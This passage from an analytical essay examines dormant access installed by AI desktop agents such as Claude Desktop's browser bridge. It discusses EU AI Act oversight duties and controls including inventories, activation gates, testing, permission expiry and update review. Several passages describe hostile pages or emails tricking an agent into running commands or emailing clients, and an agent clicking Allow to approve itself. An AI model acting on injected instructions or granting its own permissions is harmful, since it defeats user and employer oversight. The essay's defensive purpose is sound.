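It also covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Claude Desktop's classification could therefore depend on whether Anthropic's advertising,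 instructions and terms all rule out tasks such as sorting job applications. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not bind the courts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives reasons to think that its oversight rule for high-risk AI systems does not cover unused functions. It requires that people can oversee these systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use", and it aims to reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to interpret and override a system's output and to stop the system with a button or something similar. An idle bridge has no output to interpret or override, and it is not running, so there is nothing to stop.

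A recent amendment to another part of the Act supports this narrow reading. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate certain sexual material. The ban can apply to providers because of what a system can do, if its capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. EU lawmakers can evidently write rules about a system's capabilities, but they wrote Article 14 about the period when a system is in use.

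Article 14 can be read more widely to cover capabilities nobody has used, because it refers to the system being in use, not each of its functions. Somebody who chats with Claude Desktop every day is using the system, which includes the bridge. Overseers must also be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and a capacity is something it can do, whether or not it has done it. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, which is difficult if they do not know what it can reach. Providers also have to identify oversight measures before they put the system on the market, when nobody has used any of it.

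Research on how to apply Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits this reading. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of agents has to begin before the agent acts, because checking every action removes the benefit of having an agent and checking overall patterns catches harm too late. They consider this compatible with Article 14. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the article into practical checks, including whether users can enable and disable AI functions. An assessor could check this for a function that has never run.

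The wider reading is more convincing for an unused function inside a system that people are using. A provider could still object that overseers need to understand only "relevant" capacities, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". That objection would be reasonable for a translation feature that nobody opens, but weak for a link to the user's signed-in accounts. The narrow reading is better where nobody uses the system at all, because a high-risk application that came with a new laptop and has never been opened is not in use in any ordinary sense.

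Even on the wider reading, Article 14 would give limited help to someone in Hanff's position. It relies on people whom a deployer, such as an employer, assigns to oversee the system, and the Act does not treat someone using AI for private purposes as a deployer. The provider would still have to design the system for oversight, but no one at home would be assigned to oversee it. Deployers' duties are modest too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes their monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspending the system when certain risks arise. It also argues that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice.

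The draft technical standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, may settle some of these questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the standard will have to deal with the risk that agents evade oversight. A requirement to list all installed access, including access nobody has used, would be a sensible addition.

The transitional rules could reward vendors for installing capabilities before they are used. Except for systems intended for public authorities, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Adding browser control to an assistant in 2028 might well count as a significant change. If the vendor had installed the browser bridge in 2027 and only switched it on in 2028, it could argue that the design had stayed the same. A regulator should reject that argument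 if switching the bridge on lets the system reach things it could not reach before, but the amending law does not address the point.

### An inventory of installed access

An inventory lists what software on a device can reach, whether or not it has done so. macOS has a partial one. It notifies users when an application adds a background item, and System Settings lists the applications that have such items, each with a switch. Someone who doesn't recognize an application can turn off its background items before they have done anything.

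The macOS list of background items omits native messaging manifests because they are files in a browser's folder, not background items. Hanff notes in That Privacy Guy that macOS has hidden the parent folder from ordinary view since 2011.

Names can also mislead. The manifest's description field reads "Claude Browser Extension Native Host", which a user might reasonably take for a harmless part of an application they installed. Hanff would have called the file something like `com.anthropic.browser_agent_bridge` and described in it what the bridge can do. Most people would learn very little from an inventory that only copied vendors' labels, even if it were complete. It needs a plain description of what each component can do, such as "can start a program that reads all your files".

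The operating system is best placed to keep the list because it can detect what every application installs. Browser makers would have to report their registered hosts to it, and vendors would have to describe each item's reach. An employer can collect the lists from its own machines, but this may intrude on employees' privacy by revealing a health application or a job search. Chan and colleagues recommend, for information about agents generally, that each party get only the detail it needs. An employer rarely needs more than the entries for items that can access company data.

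Notices also have to reach people. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 release notes that it had fixed a Windows bug that kept one notice from ever appearing. The notice was supposed to tell users, the first time they ran Claude, that it keeps running in the notification area after they close the window.

People also have to read the list. Baum and colleagues warn that documents and inspection records can create an illusion of control, in which an organisation has all the paperwork of oversight but changes nothing. An inventory with 300 entries that led to no decisions would be an example.

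### A gate at activation

A gate keeps a capability from running until an authorised person approves it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate for organisations in which an agent must be registered before it can run. Registration requires a documented purpose, a risk classification and an owner. The gate can be applied to an agent that has never acted because it depends on the agent's documents rather than its behaviour.

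An employer can set up a similar control for browser bridges. Chrome has a policy that blocks native messaging hosts by name, or blocks all of them except those on a list. With the second setting, Chrome would not start Anthropic's helper until an administrator added it to the list, even if the manifest was on the disk and an employee had installed a permitted extension.

People who manage their own computers need the platform to ask for their approval. In February 2026 Microsoft announced plans for Windows to ask users before an application accesses files, the camera or the microphone, or installs other software they did not intend to install. Users would be able to review and change their answers, and Microsoft said it would expect applications and AI agents to be more transparent about what they do. This would make Windows work more like a phone. But the plans focus on particular resources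 and unwanted installations, so they would cover a registry key that lets an extension start a program already on the computer only if Microsoft explicitly included it.

Any gate defined by its subject will have gaps of this kind. Constantin gives an example from competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to show users a choice of browsers at first use. Cowork's browser never triggers that screen, because the law does not designate Anthropic and the user never opens the browser as a separate product.

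The studies of approval rates suggest that prompts also lose their effect when people see too many. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would comply with the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. A gate at activation avoids this because it requires approval only once per capability. For the same reason, it provides no protection later, when the agent uses an approved link for something the approver did not expect.

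Baum and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the person responsible for an agent set rules, values and "escalation conditions" before it starts. The conditions determine when the agent must hand a decision back. In their example, a research-group leader has an agent that sorts and answers dozens of messages an hour. She could not check each one without doing the work herself, but she could specify which messages need her attention.

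One useful rule would be for the AI to stop before using any tool for the first time. This would cover tools the user has never heard of, whereas a rule against using the Claude bridge helps only people who know the bridge exists. The first-use rule would interrupt a new user fairly often in the first week and rarely after that.

The software around the agent should enforce such a rule, because an agent that a hostile web page has deceived may ignore its instructions. The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself, as it could by clicking Allow if it controls the mouse. macOS requires the user to authenticate before it loads a new daemon, and a password or fingerprint is much harder for an agent to supply than a click, provided the user has not given the agent the password.

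### Testing before release

The vendor can test a dormant capability before any user has it. The simplest test is to install the application on a clean machine and compare the disk, permissions and background services before and after. The tester then deletes each new file, restarts the application and checks which files return. This test would have taken Anthropic an afternoon, and it includes the step missing from Hanff's audit.

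The next test is to switch on every dormant function in a controlled environment and try to misuse it. For the Claude bridge, testers would install each of the three permitted extensions, send malformed messages to the helper and put hostile instructions on web pages. A regulator can require part of this work. Under the FTC's order, Zoom must check each update for features that bypass another program's safeguards.

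Sharkey and colleagues point out the main limit of behavioural tests, which can show that a system has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. They add that tests are of little use unless a bad result has consequences, such as stopping the release.

Another limit, which Chan and colleagues identify, is that tests before release cannot account for the tools that users connect later. An assistant with ten optional connections, each on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and five more connections raise the number to 32,768. A vendor can test each connection alone and the riskiest pairs, but not every combination that customers will assemble. An assistant that can read email and one that can run commands may each pass, but an assistant that can do both could run a command contained in an email.

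Ordinary faults also get through, and some create dormant access. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed two such faults in the version of Claude Desktop that organisations run through other companies' AI services. One made the application ignore the default that administrators can set, in their policy for the tools Claude may use, for every tool they have not named. The other made some connections and sign-ins request wider access than the administrator had configured.

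A log of actions might not have shown either fault. If an administrator allowed Claude to read calendars and the application also obtained permission to change them, the extra permission could have gone unused for months. The administrator would have noticed it only by comparing the configuration with the access actually granted. After the vendor has tested the product, employers should therefore test their own settings by trying to use a tool that the policy forbids.

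### Expiry after non-use

Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as location, contacts and the microphone, from applications that the user has not opened for a few months. Google later extended this to phones running versions as old as Android 6. If the user returns to the application, it has to request the permissions again. Automatic withdrawal is the safer default, though users can exempt individual applications.

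Automatically revoking unused access is the control best suited to capabilities that everyone has forgotten, because no one has to remember them. The platform has to do this because an application's developer has little reason to give up the application's access. An employer could apply the same rule to its accounts by cancelling access tokens that no one has used for 90 days.

However, Android's rule counts use of the whole app. If someone opens a messaging app every day but has never made a voice call in it, the app keeps its microphone permission. Claude Desktop would have the same problem, because many people chat with it daily and never connect it to a browser. An expiry rule for agents would have to track each capability separately.

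Some capabilities are also important even though people seldom need them. A program that restores files from a backup may sit unused for three years and then be essential. If its access had expired, the user would find out only when they needed to recover their files. The platform could exempt a short list of such capabilities, but vendors would all want theirs included.

### Review when an update widens reach

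If an update to a Chrome extension asks for permissions that carry an additional warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. The user does not have to follow the extension's development, because the browser compares the old and new lists of permissions.

The comparison covers only declared permissions, so it misses an update that lets the helper program do more without changing its manifest. A better review would compare what each version can do, which would require vendors to publish that information in machine-readable form. If version 12 could fill in forms only when asked and version 13 can do so on a schedule, the platform would then ask for the user's consent again.

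Employers have more information, but keeping up with it takes a lot of work. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Desktop with published notes between 5 and 23 June 2026. On 16 June it introduced a setting that let administrators disable every beta feature at once. Two days later it deprecated that setting in favour of a separate one for each feature. In the same release it renamed the setting that lets Claude analyse attached files by running code, and told administrators to update any configuration that used the old name.

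The renamed function stayed off by default, so a configuration that nobody updated would have failed safely. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default, and the same argument applies to updates. Anthropic followed this approach with a new connection to Microsoft 365, which requests read-only access unless an administrator grants more. If vendors ship new functions switched off, an agent gains no new powers when an overworked administrator misses a release note.

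Comparing files or permissions would not reveal an improvement to the model on the vendor's servers. The vendor would have to announce it, and an employer might set its own rule, such as reviewing every connection to company accounts whenever the default model changes.

### An inventory for one laptop

Suppose an employee of a small accounting firm has a Mac with Claude Desktop and Chrome, but no Claude extension. On 5 December 2026, the firm's administrator and the employee list five items of access. The laptop and the dates are imaginary, but the first two items follow what Hanff and others found.

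| Item | Placed by | Reach | Trigger | Last used | Expiry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bridge manifests | Claude Desktop, at launch | A helper program with the user's full file access; the signed-in browser | A call from a permitted extension | Never | None; the application rewrites them | Block the host in the browser |
| Gemini Nano | Chrome | Text, images or sound that a page or extension supplies | A call from a page, an extension or Chrome | Unknown | Chrome may delete it after 30 days or when space runs low | Keep |
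| Microphone permission for a meeting application | The employee, in February | Sound near the laptop while the application runs | The application starts recording | 11 March | None | Withdraw |
| Restore helper of a backup program | The backup program, with the employee's approval | Every file on the disk | The employee starts a restore | Never | None | Keep, and test it once a year |
| Email token held by an assistant | The email service, after the employee agreed | Reading and sending mail | Any task that involves email | Reading: yesterday. Sending: never | None until someone revokes it | Replace with a read-only token |

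Neither the manifests nor the restore helper has been used, but they call for opposite decisions. Both give access to files, but the firm bought the backup program so it could restore files when needed, while nobody there has asked for the browser control that the manifests allow. A yearly test also helps the firm learn how the helper behaves.

The microphone permission is the easiest case, because asking again takes one click at the next meeting. The employee can withdraw the permission in System Settings without the administrator's help.

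The entry for Gemini Nano is the least satisfactory. Chrome doesn't show when a website uses the model, so the administrator cannot fill in the "last used" column. They keep the model because the employee wants scam detection and it has no access to files. Someone who did not want that protection could turn off On-device AI and get 4 GB back.

A simple check for unused credentials would not flag the email token, because the assistant used it yesterday. But the assistant has only read mail and has never used the token's permission to send. If a hostile message deceived the assistant, it could use that permission to email the firm's clients. The inventory therefore needs a separate last-used date for each permission. Switching to a read-only token removes the risk without changing the employee's work.

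The manifests are the hardest to deal with. If the administrator sets a rule to delete any manifest left unused for 30 days, a cleaning program might count from the date the file was last modified. But Hanff found 31 rounds of installation in Claude Desktop's logs, and each write resets that date. If the employee opens the application regularly, the manifests would probably never reach 30 days.

Suppose instead that the program keeps its own record of calls to the helper and correctly finds none. It deletes the manifests at 3 a.m. on the thirtieth day. The employee opens Claude Desktop at 9 a.m., and if Hanff is right that the application rewrites the manifests at every launch, they are back within a second. If the 30-day count then restarts, the manifests are present for all but six of every 726 hours, or more than 99% of the time. The program would still report a successful deletion every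 month.

The rule fails because it removes the file but not the application's instruction to write it. For the rule to work, the authorisation itself has to expire. The browser would record that the permission for this host had lapsed and ignore any manifest for it, new or old, until the user approved the host again. macOS already keeps records of consent for services that are gone, so there is no technical obstacle to keeping a record of refusal.

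Until browsers do this, the administrator can get the same result by blocking the host by name through Chrome's policy. Chrome will then not start the helper, even if Claude Desktop rewrites the manifest. The firm would need an equivalent policy in any other browser it installs later, because the manifests for those browsers are already in place.

People at home have no administrator and would find such policies awkward to set, so they depend on the vendor to remember a refusal. Anthropic has done this elsewhere in Claude Desktop. Since 5 June 2026, built-in connectors that a user disconnects have stayed disconnected after a restart.
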